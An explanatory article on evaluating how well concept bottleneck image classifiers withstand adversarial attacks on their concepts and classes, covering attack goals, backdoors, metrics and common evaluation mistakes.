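# Measuring the Robustness of Interpretable Classifiers to Attacks on Their Concepts

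## Classifiers that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two stages. It first estimates a set of named properties, or concepts, such as "curved beak" or "black wings", and then computes the class from those estimates alone. One layer of a CBM has a number for each concept, whereas the numbers in an ordinary neural network's layers between pixels and class have no agreed meaning. A user can therefore see which concepts the CBM detected and overwrite any estimate that looks wrong. An attacker who can alter the image can corrupt either the concepts or the class while the other stays correct, so measuring a CBM's robustness requires measuring both.

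### The concept layer and the head

Researchers built classifiers of this kind for faces and animals as early as 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, adapting it to almost any modern network. They write the model as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The function $g$ turns the image $x$ into $K$ numbers, one per concept, and $f$ turns those numbers into a class. The last layer of $g$ is the concept layer, its outputs are the concept scores, and $f$ is the head. To convert an existing network, they resize one of its layers to $K$ neurons and add a training loss that pulls each neuron's output towards its concept's label. Their head for bird photographs is a single linear layer, so each class score is a weighted sum of concept scores, while their head for knee X-rays is a small three-layer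 network.

For each yes-or-no concept, the layer produces a real number called a logit, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps to a score between 0 and 1. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, an early study of attacks on CBMs, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) count a concept as present, or active, when its score is at least 0.5. A concept flip occurs when the score crosses this threshold in either direction.

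The head usually doesn't use this threshold. In two of the three training modes that Koh and colleagues study, it takes the raw logits as input. If a logit rises from 1 to 6, the sigmoid score goes from 0.73 to 0.998 and the list of active concepts stays the same, but every class score with a weight on that concept shifts by five times the weight. If a logit rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the concept flips but the class scores hardly change. The concepts a user reads can therefore be a poor guide to the numbers that determine the class, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring robustness. Giving the head sigmoid scores instead reduces this mismatch, but when Koh and colleagues tried it on a bird model, the class error rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

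The training modes differ in what the head learns from:

- **Independent**: $g$ learns concepts from images, $f$ learns classes from the true concept labels, and the two meet only at test time.
- **Sequential**: $g$ learns first and then stays fixed, and $f$ learns from the scores that $g$ produces.
- **Joint**: both learn at once, by minimising the class loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss.

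On the bird data, the sequential model of Koh and colleagues had a class error of 0.243 and a concept error of 0.034. A standard network without concepts had a class error of 0.175. The joint model had lower errors than the sequential model, at 0.199 for classes and 0.031 for concepts, but with a small $\lambda$, joint training can make a concept neuron encode whatever helps the classification. On the knee X-rays, the concept scores of a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ drifted so far from the real concepts that replacing the scores with the true values made the grading slightly worse. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list this problem, known as concept leakage, as the first major flaw researchers found in CBMs.

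Joint CBMs trained on the bird data can therefore differ between papers. Sinha and colleagues used a concept weight of 0.001, where Koh and colleagues report 0.01, and got a concept error of 0.13 instead of 0.031. The lower weight probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because their sequential model's concept error (0.07) was also about twice the original's, and sequential training doesn't use a concept weight. They also found that attacks on the concepts usually succeeded more often against joint models than against sequential ones. A CBM's robustness figure is hard to interpret without the training mode, concept weight and clean concept error.

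### Concepts without annotating every image

The original method needs concept labels on the training images, which few datasets have. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start instead from a trained network. For each concept they take 50 pairs of images with and without it, possibly from another dataset, fit a linear boundary between the two groups in the network's internal representation, and keep the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The concept score is the projection of a new image's representation onto this direction, and a sparse linear head predicts the class from the scores. When they lack example images, they obtain the direction from the concept's name through CLIP, a model trained to place images and captions in a shared space. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, also automate the choice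 of concepts. They prompt the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class, filter the answers, and train each concept neuron so that its activations across the training images follow CLIP's similarity between those images and the concept's name. They then drop any neuron that matches poorly on held-out images. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove the dependence on CLIP, and *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extends the post-hoc approach by decomposing a trained network's representations.

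These variants complicate an evaluation. A projection is not a probability, so 0.5 is not a meaningful threshold, and whoever counts flips must choose and state another. The concept scores may also be poor before any attack. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the labels that CLIP supplies as noisy and in practice often incomplete, and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that a model can classify accurately even when its concept activations do not match their names. If the "curved beak" neuron does not track curved beaks on clean photographs, it is hard to say what an attacker gains by flipping it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid version that adds a direct path from the network's representation to the class. This raised accuracy from 0.520 to 0.680 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, but it also allows an attack to change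 the predicted class without changing any concept score.

### Perturbations, norms and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that the model's output goes wrong. Write it as $\delta$, so that the attacked image is $x + \delta$. The attacker may aim at the class, at the concepts or at both, and the budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation allowed. "Largest" needs a way of measuring size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

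- The **L-infinity norm**, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the biggest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 0.03 lets the attacker change every pixel, each by at most 0.03.
- The **L2 norm**, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is ordinary Euclidean distance. It allows a large change in a few places or a slight one everywhere.
- The **L0 norm** is the number of pixels that differ at all, however much each one differs.

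A perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another. If each of the 268,203 values in a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Koh and colleagues use for birds, changes by 0.01, the L-infinity size is 0.01, which nobody would notice. The L2 size is about 5.2, and the L0 size is 89,401 because every pixel changes. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives 1 in all three norms. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception exactly, and they use them largely because earlier work did.

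The reported distance also depends on the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner use pixel values from 0 to 1, while other work uses 0 to 255, where the same change is numerically 255 times larger. An L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. Sinha and colleagues give L-infinity budgets of 0.2 for birds, 30 for handwritten digits and 10 for knee X-rays, although their formulation keeps pixels between 0 and 1. A budget of 30 would not restrict an attack on that scale, so the three budgets presumably refer to different scales, and readers cannot rank the attacks by strength without knowing which scale each one uses.

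The same norms apply to the concept vector. Sinha and Zhang separate input-space attacks, which alter the image, from concept-space attacks, which alter the concept values directly. The natural budget in concept space is the number of altered concepts, an L0 count. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, for instance, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) randomly select a number of concepts inside an image generator, switch each to its opposite state, and test classifiers on the resulting image. The experimenters impose these flips, and their number gives the size of the perturbation. Papers also use "concept flips" for observed flips, which appear in a tested model's own concept layer after an attack on the image and are an outcome of that attack.

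### The bird and object datasets

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is annotated with 312 yes-or-no attributes, which CBM studies often reduce to 112. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) assembled RIVAL-10 from ImageNet in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. It has about 26,000 images in ten everyday classes, such as truck and frog. Each image is labelled for 18 attributes, such as "wheels" and "floppy ears".

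A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, supplied each CUB annotation, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that were then present in at least ten species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings, including one whose wings are out of view. They acknowledge that occlusion, sex and age all produce exceptions. A concept prediction can therefore be marked wrong even when it describes the photograph correctly. RIVAL-10 does not have this problem, because its images are labeled individually.

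Papers that test on CUB also use concept vocabularies of different sizes. Koh and colleagues use 112 concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues use 211 of their own, and Zhang and colleagues use 15 by default. An attack that flips five concepts therefore changes a third of the smallest vocabulary but only about 2% of the largest.

### A correct class with a wrong concept

An attack can corrupt a model's concept predictions without changing the class it predicts. The standard example comes from medicine. The Osteoarthritis Initiative collected knee X-rays from people with osteoarthritis or at high risk of it, and radiologists graded the severity of the disease in each. Koh and colleagues built a CBM on these images that predicts ten clinical concepts, including narrowing of the joint space and osteophytes (bone spurs), and computes the grade from them. Sinha and colleagues show an X-ray with a perturbation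 too faint to see. The perturbation raises the score for bone spurs on one side of the thigh bone to a very high value but does not change the predicted grade.

An evaluation of only the final output would count this as a success for the model. But a doctor reading the concepts would find a large bone spur that does not exist, which Sinha and colleagues suggest could lead to needless medication or even an operation. The unchanged grade gives the doctor no reason to doubt the concepts.

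The case is a researchers' illustration, not a clinical incident, and it assumes that the attacker has access to the image file. How serious the attack is depends on whether someone acts on the concepts. Sinha and colleagues class bird and digit recognition as low risk. But people usually accept a CBM over a slightly more accurate standard network because they want to read its concepts, so a false concept is a failure in the part of the model they chose it for.

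The choice of output also explains how two seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. Zhang and colleagues recount that one group measured final class predictions and reported in 2024 that concept bottlenecks improve robustness, while Sinha and colleagues had found that the concepts themselves are fragile.

### A five-concept model for the calculations

A model small enough to calculate by hand makes the later measures easier to check. This one has five concepts, three classes (A, B and C) and a linear head with no bias term. Each class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores, using the weights in that class's column, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The numbers are invented. The "attacked" column represents the concept layer's output after someone perturbs the image.

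| Concept | Weight for A | Weight for B | Weight for C | Clean score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Curved beak | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Long tail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| White belly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Red crown | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the clean image, class A scores $2 \times 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.5$, class B scores $2 \times 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.1$, and class C scores $0.4 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.6$, so the model predicts A. After the attack, the scores are 2.0 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.8 for C, so the model still predicts A.

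The drop in "long tail" lowers the scores of A and B by 0.3 each, because the concept has a weight of 1 for both classes, so it doesn't narrow the gap between them. The rise in "curved beak" adds 0.5 to B's score, but at 0.45 the concept is still inactive under a threshold of 0.5. A user who looks only at active concepts sees "black wings, long tail" before the attack and "black wings, white belly" after it. The second explanation for A therefore includes "white belly", which has no weight for A and counts only towards C.

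## Choosing and running the attack

A CBM's measured robustness depends on where the perturbation enters the system, what the attacker tries to change, and how well the attack is run. A badly run attack fails, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Where the perturbation enters

An attack on the pixels comes closest to a realistic threat, because the attacker alters an image file and the whole model processes it, from the concept layer through to the head. With a small budget, the photograph still shows the same bird, so any change to a correct concept or class is an error.

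A perturbation can also enter through an image generator. Zhang and colleagues use a generator that turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. They switch concepts inside the generator and also add a bounded amount of noise to the latent code. This lets them compare a CBM and a standard classifier on the same pictures, even though the standard classifier has no concept layer. The drawback is that the changed picture may show a different bird. If the generator turns black wings white, for example, the classifier's new answer may be correct.

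An attack that edits the classifier's concept vector directly, rather than the image, tests only the head. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) derives a formula for such an edit when the head is linear. Its abstract describes perturbations "operating on input pixels", but the method adds them to the concept vector, so it doesn't show whether a small change to an image could produce the same vector. Readers can tell which kind of attack a published evaluation used by checking which variable its equations add the perturbation $\delta$ to.

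Finally, an attacker may corrupt the data that the model learns from, so that the damage only appears later.

### What the attacker tries to change

For ordinary classifiers, the usual division is between untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, and targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) keeps this division for a model that infers the class from recognised concepts. But a CBM also shows its concepts to the user, which gives the attacker more options:

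- Change the concepts and keep the class. The user gets the right answer with a false explanation.
- Change the class and keep the concepts. The explanation looks the same as before, but the answer is wrong.
- Change the class through the concepts. The answer is wrong, and the altered concepts appear to support it.
- Break a logical rule, for instance by making the model report a red octagon that is not a stop sign.

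In a CBM without a bypass, an attack can change the class only by changing the concept scores, because the head has no other input. The second and third goals differ in whether any score crosses the threshold in the process.

Most of these attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD) or something close to it. The attacker writes down a quantity $J$ that grows as the goal gets nearer, computes how each pixel affects it, and takes many small steps:

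$$x' \leftarrow x' + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} J)$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked image and $\eta$ is the step size. After each step, PGD clips the image to keep it within the budget and the valid pixel range. In the table below, $s_j$ is the score of concept $j$, $y$ is the class the model predicts for the clean image, and $m$ is $y$'s class score minus the runner-up's. $T$ is a set of active concepts to remove, $N$ is a set of inactive concepts to add, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive weights.

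| Goal | Quantity $J$ to increase | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Erase concepts | $a\,m - b\sum_{j \in T} s_j$ | Concepts in $T$ inactive, class still $y$ |
| Introduce concepts | $a\,m + b\sum_{j \in N} s_j$ | Concepts in $N$ active, class still $y$ |
| Do both (confounding) | $a\,m + b\sum_{j \in N} s_j - c\sum_{j \in T} s_j$ | Both sets flipped, class still $y$ |
| Change class, keep concepts | $-m$, with a correction near the thresholds | Class not $y$, same active concepts |
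| Change class through concepts | $-a\,m + b\sum_{j \in N} s_j - c\sum_{j \in T} s_j$ | Class not $y$, chosen concepts flipped |
| Break "$p$ and $q$ imply class $r$" | $s_p \, s_q \,(1 - P(r))$ | $p$ and $q$ active, class not $r$ |

The lead $m$ is a better choice than the score of class $y$ alone. In the five-concept model, for example, "long tail" raises the scores of A and B equally, so it doesn't protect A.

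### Erasing, introducing and confounding concepts

Sinha and colleagues define three attacks that change the predicted concepts without changing the predicted class. Each one maximises the number of targeted concepts that cross the threshold, while keeping the perturbation within an L-infinity budget and the pixels between 0 and 1. Gradient methods can't optimise this count directly because it is flat everywhere except at the threshold, so in practice the attack optimises the concept scores instead.

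The erasure attack removes one concept at a time:

1. Record the predicted class and the active concepts of the clean image, and pick one active concept as the target.
2. Compute $J$ and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel by 0.0001 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
4. If the target's score is now below 0.5 and the class is unchanged, record a success and stop.
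5. If the class has changed, the perturbation has reached the budget or 1,000 steps have passed, record a failure and stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

They then start again from the clean image with the next active concept. The introduction attack instead raises all the inactive concepts together, for up to 5,000 steps, with five times as much weight on the concepts as on the class. They don't run it on the knee X-rays, where concepts have continuous values and none counts as absent. The confounding attack also runs for up to 5,000 steps and pushes the active concepts down while pushing the inactive ones up.

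The table above gives the correct signs for implementing these attacks, while the published pseudocode has some of them wrong. The erasure pseudocode adds the target concept's score to the quantity it increases, which would strengthen the concept it is meant to remove. The confounding pseudocode likewise adds the scores of the active concepts. A separate formula for the class term has a minus sign that would lower the score of the class the attack is supposed to preserve. These are probably errors in the write-up, since an attack that strengthened active concepts could hardly have erased about two thirds of them, as the reported attack did. But someone who copied the pseudocode would erase almost nothing and might conclude that the model was robust.

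The stopping rule also matters. Suppose an attacker wants to erase "black wings" in the five-concept model and the other scores stay fixed. Class A scores $2s + 0.7$, where $s$ is the score for black wings, and class B scores 1.1. The concept becomes inactive when $s$ falls below 0.5, but A loses its lead once $s$ reaches 0.2. The attack has to stop between these two values, and a large step can skip that range entirely. Immediately after moving the pixels, the published pseudocode checks whether the concept has flipped, but it checks the class only at the start of the next round. Read literally, it would count an image as a success even if the class had also changed. It is safer to check on the same image that the concept has flipped and the class has not, and to save the first image that meets both conditions.

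The pseudocode also stops when the perturbation reaches the budget. PGD would clip the perturbation and continue, since other pixels may still be able to change. Stopping early makes the attack weaker than the budget allows.

### Changing the class while the concepts stay the same

Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, pursue the opposite goal, which is to change the class without flipping any concept. Their attack is ordinary PGD against the class, with a correction for concepts that are about to flip. At every step, the correction applies to concepts whose logit lies within a small distance of zero, which is the threshold of 0.5 on the sigmoid scale. If a pixel's planned step would push one of those concepts closer to flipping, the step is multiplied by a number between −1 and 0. With −0.1, which worked slightly better than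 the other values they tried, the pixel moves a tenth of the planned step in the opposite direction. The attack fails if any concept flips, if the correction applies to every pixel, or if the steps run out before the class changes. Here too the prose is more reliable than the pseudocode, which reverses the comparison used for the correction.

On bird images that the model had classified correctly, the attack succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 16.2% for plain PGD. The gap was much smaller on synthetic images of geometric shapes: 35.5% against 31.4% with five concepts, and 26.6% against 22.5% with nine. This is probably because the bird model has 112 concepts, which gives an unguided attack many more thresholds to cross by accident. These rates probably understate what an attacker could do, because the algorithm ends the attempt the first time a concept crosses its threshold instead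 of stepping back, and Opsahl and Antun say they did not try to build the best possible attack.

The attack exploits the mismatch between the numbers the head takes as input and the list of active concepts, but it doesn't work on every head. In the five-concept model, black wings and long tail are active and the other three concepts are not. As long as that holds, A scores at least 1.5, C scores less than 1.5, and B scores less than A because curved beak stays below black wings. A perturbation of any size therefore can't change the class without flipping at least one concept between active and inactive.

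An explanation that stays the same under attack isn't necessarily correct. About half of the bird images already had 15 or more wrong concepts before any attack.

The stated budget for these attacks is 1, which is too large to have any effect, so the real limit is the step size times the number of steps. For birds this is $0.000075 \times 300 = 0.0225$. Opsahl and Antun normalise their pixels, which for birds means dividing each colour channel by roughly 0.225. If the steps apply to the normalised values, the limit is about 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale, or just over one of the 255 grey levels; if they apply to the original values, it is nearly six grey levels. For the shapes, 800 steps of 0.001 allow a change of 0.8, which is far too large to be imperceptible, although an attack that stops at its first success may use much less.

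### Breaking a rule

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose attacks on rules that link concepts to classes, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". An image breaks this rule if the model detects both concepts but not the class. They make the rule differentiable with fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. In one version, "and" becomes multiplication and "not $p$" becomes $1 - p$. With scores of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign, the rule is violated to the degree $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.036$, and the attack tries to raise this number.

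An ordinary attack on the class is a rule attack whose rule has no conditions. Adding conditions can only shrink the set of images that count as successes. For example, an attack on the class might hide the red colour, which would make "not a stop sign" a consistent conclusion. The rule attack excludes such cases and finds only images for which the model's outputs contradict each other. The same idea applies to rules that involve only concepts, such as "a beak has only one shape". Dankworth and Schwalbe prove the relation to ordinary attacks, but they only hypothesize the practical benefits, such as more useful examples for retraining.

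### Backdoors, concept examples and prototypes

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants through the training data and later sets off with a trigger. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the trigger is a pattern of concept values. The basic method, CAT, picks concepts that have little to do with the target class, sets them all to 1 or all to 0 in a small share of the training examples, and relabels those examples as the target class. A stronger version, CAT+, picks concepts and values one by one according to how strongly they are associated with the target. On CUB, with a trigger of 20 of the 116 concepts and 5% of the training data poisoned, CAT succeeded on 35.9% of test images and CAT+ on 87.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 80.7% to about 78–79%. However, Lai, Yang and colleagues write the trigger directly into the concept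 vector at test time. A real attacker would need an image that makes the concept layer produce the pattern, a problem they leave largely open. Someone who can overwrite 20 concept scores may not need a backdoor, so an evaluation should also apply the trigger to an unpoisoned model and report the difference.

An attacker can also tamper with the images that define a concept. Brown and Kvinge's *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* attacks methods that learn a concept's direction from a few example images, as post-hoc CBMs do. They perturb each example by at most 8/255 over 20 PGD steps to move its internal representation towards the average for either unrelated images or images of another concept. Moving examples towards unrelated images made "scaly" look much less important for recognising snakes, and moving them towards another concept made "corgi" look important for recognising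 honeycombs. Perturbations computed on one network mostly worked on two others with different architectures. Brown and Kvinge did not test CBMs, but a post-hoc CBM that learned its concept directions from such images would plausibly be affected too. Random noise on the examples also changed the results considerably, so an evaluation of this kind needs a random-noise control.

Prototype networks explain a decision by matching parts of an image to stored parts of training images. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the stored bird parts in three such classifiers with parts of cars and retrained briefly. The best of the three identified 85.7% of birds correctly, down from 87.2%, while explaining its decisions by resemblance to headlights and car doors. They also planted backdoors in medical classifiers, so that a small patch in a corner of the image changed the diagnosis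 while the explanation either stayed much the same or pointed to something else. They argue that CBMs are harder to attack in these ways because labels tie each concept to its name and users can compare the named concepts with the image. The claim about users looks doubtful. When Lai and colleagues asked three computer vision experts to pick out 30 poisoned samples among 60, the experts' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. Marking every sample as poisoned would have scored 0.667.

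### Telling whether the attack was too weak

A low success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poor. The most basic mistake is to attack one output and draw conclusions about another. Sinha and colleagues ran their attack on jointly trained models without the concept term, which they call the standard adversarial setting, and counted how many targeted concepts it erased. They used 500 random test images per dataset and skipped images that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly.

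| Concepts erased | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the class only | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Attack on the concepts | 67% | 66% | 62% |

An evaluator with only the first row would conclude that these concepts are almost perfectly stable. The gap is so large partly because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, the first attack is not designed to change the concepts. If it also stops as soon as the class changes, as in their pseudocode, it may take only a few steps. The first row is therefore a useful baseline for accidental damage, but it does not measure how well the concepts withstand an attack aimed at them.

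#### Budget curves and pixel scales

Attack success should rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Sinha and colleagues report the share of concepts erased at three budgets for the joint model and for one trained with their defence. The defence trains on additional images perturbed to increase the concept error.

| Dataset | Budgets | Joint model | Defended model |
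|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 65%, 99%, 99% | 23%, 31%, 36% |
| Digits | 10, 30, 50 | 53%, 67%, 70% | 18%, 22%, 24% |
| Knee X-rays | 10, 15, 20 | 62%, 71%, 74% | 1%, 1%, 1% |

On birds, the attack erases nearly everything in the joint model at a budget of 0.4, so its failures at 0.2 come from the budget or the settings that go with it. The defended model does much better against the same attack, but its curve is still rising at the largest budget. The flat line for the defended knee model needs a closer look, because the model may be that stable or its gradients may have stopped giving the attack a useful direction.

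The pixel scale of these budgets is unclear. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.2 is 51 of the 255 grey levels, which a viewer would easily notice. On a 0-to-255 scale, it is a fifth of one grey level and would vanish when the image was saved as an ordinary file. The erasure attack's thousand steps of 0.0001 can move a pixel by at most 0.1, so if the steps and budget share a scale, the attack never reaches 0.2, and raising the budget to 0.4 should change nothing. But success rose from 65% to 99%, so either the steps and budgets use different scales, or the larger budgets came with larger steps or more of them. Sinha and colleagues say they took their settings from two public benchmarks, one for digits and one for small colour photographs. The digit benchmark uses a 0-to-1 pixel scale and the photograph benchmark uses 0 to 255, which may be how the scales got mixed.

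The curves still show that the defence helped against this attack, but another laboratory could not use them to reproduce the perturbation sizes. A usable report gives the budget on the 0-to-1 scale, the step size, the number of steps, any normalisation, and the largest pixel change measured in the attacked images.

#### More steps and restarts

If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had not finished. The evaluator should keep doubling until the rate levels off, and check that step size times steps comfortably exceeds the budget. The evaluator should also add restarts, running the attack several times from random points within the budget and counting an image as broken if any run succeeds. The pseudocode of Sinha and colleagues always starts from the clean image, so repeating it on the same model gives the same result. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend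 both checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used guide. They also recommend plotting success rate against budget, increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every image.

That last test needs a change for attacks that must keep the class, because their success rate can stay below 100% at any budget. Suppose an attacker wants to flip all five concepts in the five-concept model and keep class A. With black wings and long tail below 0.5, A scores less than 1.5. With white belly and red crown at 0.5 or more, C scores at least 1.5. C therefore outscores A, and the attack is impossible even with an unlimited budget. The evaluator should therefore run the attack again without the class condition. If success then approaches 100% at large budgets, the optimisation works and the class condition was limiting success. If success stays low, the optimisation is suspect.

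#### Masked gradients

A model has masked gradients when its gradients no longer lead an attacker to the perturbations that would fool it, even though such perturbations exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They list several warning signs:

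- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks that use no gradients, or that transfer perturbations from another model, beat attacks that use the model's own gradients.
- Random search finds successful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, or an unlimited one doesn't bring it to 100%.

The defended knee model shows the last sign, at least over the three budgets tested. An easy way to investigate would be a transferred attack, which alters images to erase concepts in the undefended joint model, then feeds those images to the defended one.

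Some CBMs mask gradients by rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head, as Opsahl and Antun do in one experiment. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives a naive attack on the class no direction to follow. To attack through such a step, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner keep it when computing the prediction but replace it with a smooth function when computing the gradient.

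The sigmoid causes a milder version of the same problem. Its slope is about 0.197 at a logit of 1 but only 0.0025 at a logit of 6. If $J$ adds up sigmoid scores and a class term, a confidently predicted concept contributes about 80 times less to the gradient than an uncertain one, and the class term outweighs it. Confident concepts then seem robust even though the attack was barely optimized to change them. Using logits in $J$ instead of sigmoid scores avoids this.

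#### Adapting the attack to the defence

An attack that works on an undefended model may miss the weak point of a defended one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences whose creators had already tried to adapt attacks to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Sinha and colleagues test their defended models with the same erasure attack as the others and describe no adaptation, so the 23% on birds is best read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

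*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a standard starting point. The package combines three gradient-based attacks with one that needs no gradients, and it requires almost no tuning. In tests on more than 50 published models, it found lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one. AutoAttack targets the class, so using it unchanged on a CBM would repeat the mistake of the class-only attack above. To test the concepts, an evaluator has to replace its loss with one from the table of goals and add the check that the class stays the same.

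### Random and worst-case concept flips

Experimenters who impose flips on a concept vector also have to decide which concepts to flip. Zhang and colleagues choose at random, which gives an average over sets of concepts, while an attacker would look for the most damaging set.

The five-concept model shows how much random and worst-case success rates can differ. Suppose a flip replaces a concept score $s$ with $1 - s$. Flipping black wings lowers A's score from 2.5 to 0.9, below B's 1.1, so the class changes. None of the other four single flips changes it. A random flip therefore changes the class 20% of the time, but an attacker who can choose which concept to flip always succeeds. With two flips, five of the ten possible pairs change the class, so the random rate is 50% and the worst case is still 100%. The gap tends to be widest when a vocabulary contains many concepts that hardly affect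 the class, because most random flips then fall on those concepts. Zhang and colleagues observe that CBMs are fairly insensitive to changes in irrelevant concepts.

Random flips are a reasonable model of annotation mistakes or sensor faults, though real mistakes may cluster on certain concepts. An attacker would choose flips deliberately, so a claim about robustness to attackers requires a search for damaging ones. With 15 concepts there are only 3,003 ways to choose five, so an evaluator can try them all on each image. With 112 concepts there are about 134 million, so a greedy search is more practical. It repeatedly adds the single flip that most reduces the lead of the predicted class. Greedy search can miss flips that only do damage in combination, so its failure to find a damaging set doesn't prove that none exists.

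## Counting the concepts that flip

An evaluator has two lists of concepts for each image, one of those active before the attack and one of those active after it. Several measures summarise how much the lists differ. They divide by different quantities, so which of two models appears more robust can depend on the measure.

### Measures of change

Let $A$ be the set of active concepts on the clean image, $a$ its size, and $B$ the set of active concepts after the attack. The attack removes $\ell$ concepts from the active set and adds $g$. These counts and the vocabulary size $K$ determine all the usual measures. The last column below gives their values for the five-concept model, whose active concepts change from "black wings, long tail" to "black wings, white belly".

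| Measure | Formula for one image | Five-concept model |
|---|---|---|
| Flips per image | $\ell + g$ | 2 |
| Flip rate per concept | $(\ell + g)/K$ | 2/5 = 40% |
| Any flip | 1 if $\ell + g > 0$, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Share of active concepts retained, $r$ | $(a - \ell)/a$ | 50% |
| Share introduced, $i$ | $g/a$ | 50% |
| Jaccard similarity, $J$ | $\lvert A \cap B\rvert / \lvert A \cup B\rvert$ | 1/3 |

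Evaluations usually average each measure over the test images. For "any flip", that average is the share of images with at least one flip. Computing the flip rate separately for each concept shows which concepts are fragile.

Jaccard similarity is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. It follows from $r$ and $i$. The lists share $ra$ concepts, and together they contain the $a$ original concepts plus the $ia$ new ones, so

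$$J = \frac{ra}{a + ia} = \frac{r}{1+i}.$$

In the example this gives $0.5/1.5 = 1/3$. The formula holds for each image but not for averages. Suppose one image keeps all its concepts and gains an equal number of new ones ($r = 1$, $i = 1$, $J = 0.5$), while another loses all its concepts and gains none ($r = i = J = 0$). The average of $J$ is 0.25, but putting the average $r$ and $i$ into the formula gives 0.33. An evaluator should therefore compute $J$ for each image before averaging.

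None of these measures counts the 0.25 rise in the score for "curved beak", because the score stayed below 0.5. The rise that activated "white belly" was smaller, at 0.2.

### The threshold and the number of active concepts

Moving the threshold changes every measure, even though the scores stay the same. The five-concept model gives these results for the same attack:

| Threshold | Flips | $r$ | $i$ | $J$ |
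|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 100% | 33% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

An evaluator could choose a threshold that makes this attack look harmless. Fixing the threshold on clean images before running any attack is safer, and reporting results for at least one other threshold provides a check. The number of clean scores close to the threshold is also informative, because a model with many such scores can show many flips even under a tiny perturbation.

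The number of active concepts affects $r$, $i$ and $J$, but not the flip rate. Suppose two models have 100 concepts each, and an attack flips 10% of the active concepts and 10% of the inactive ones in both. A model with 50 active concepts loses 5 and gains 5, so $J = 45/55 = 0.82$. A model with 10 active concepts loses 1 and gains 9, so $J = 9/19 = 0.47$. Both have ten flips and a flip rate of 10%, but the second model's explanation changes much more.

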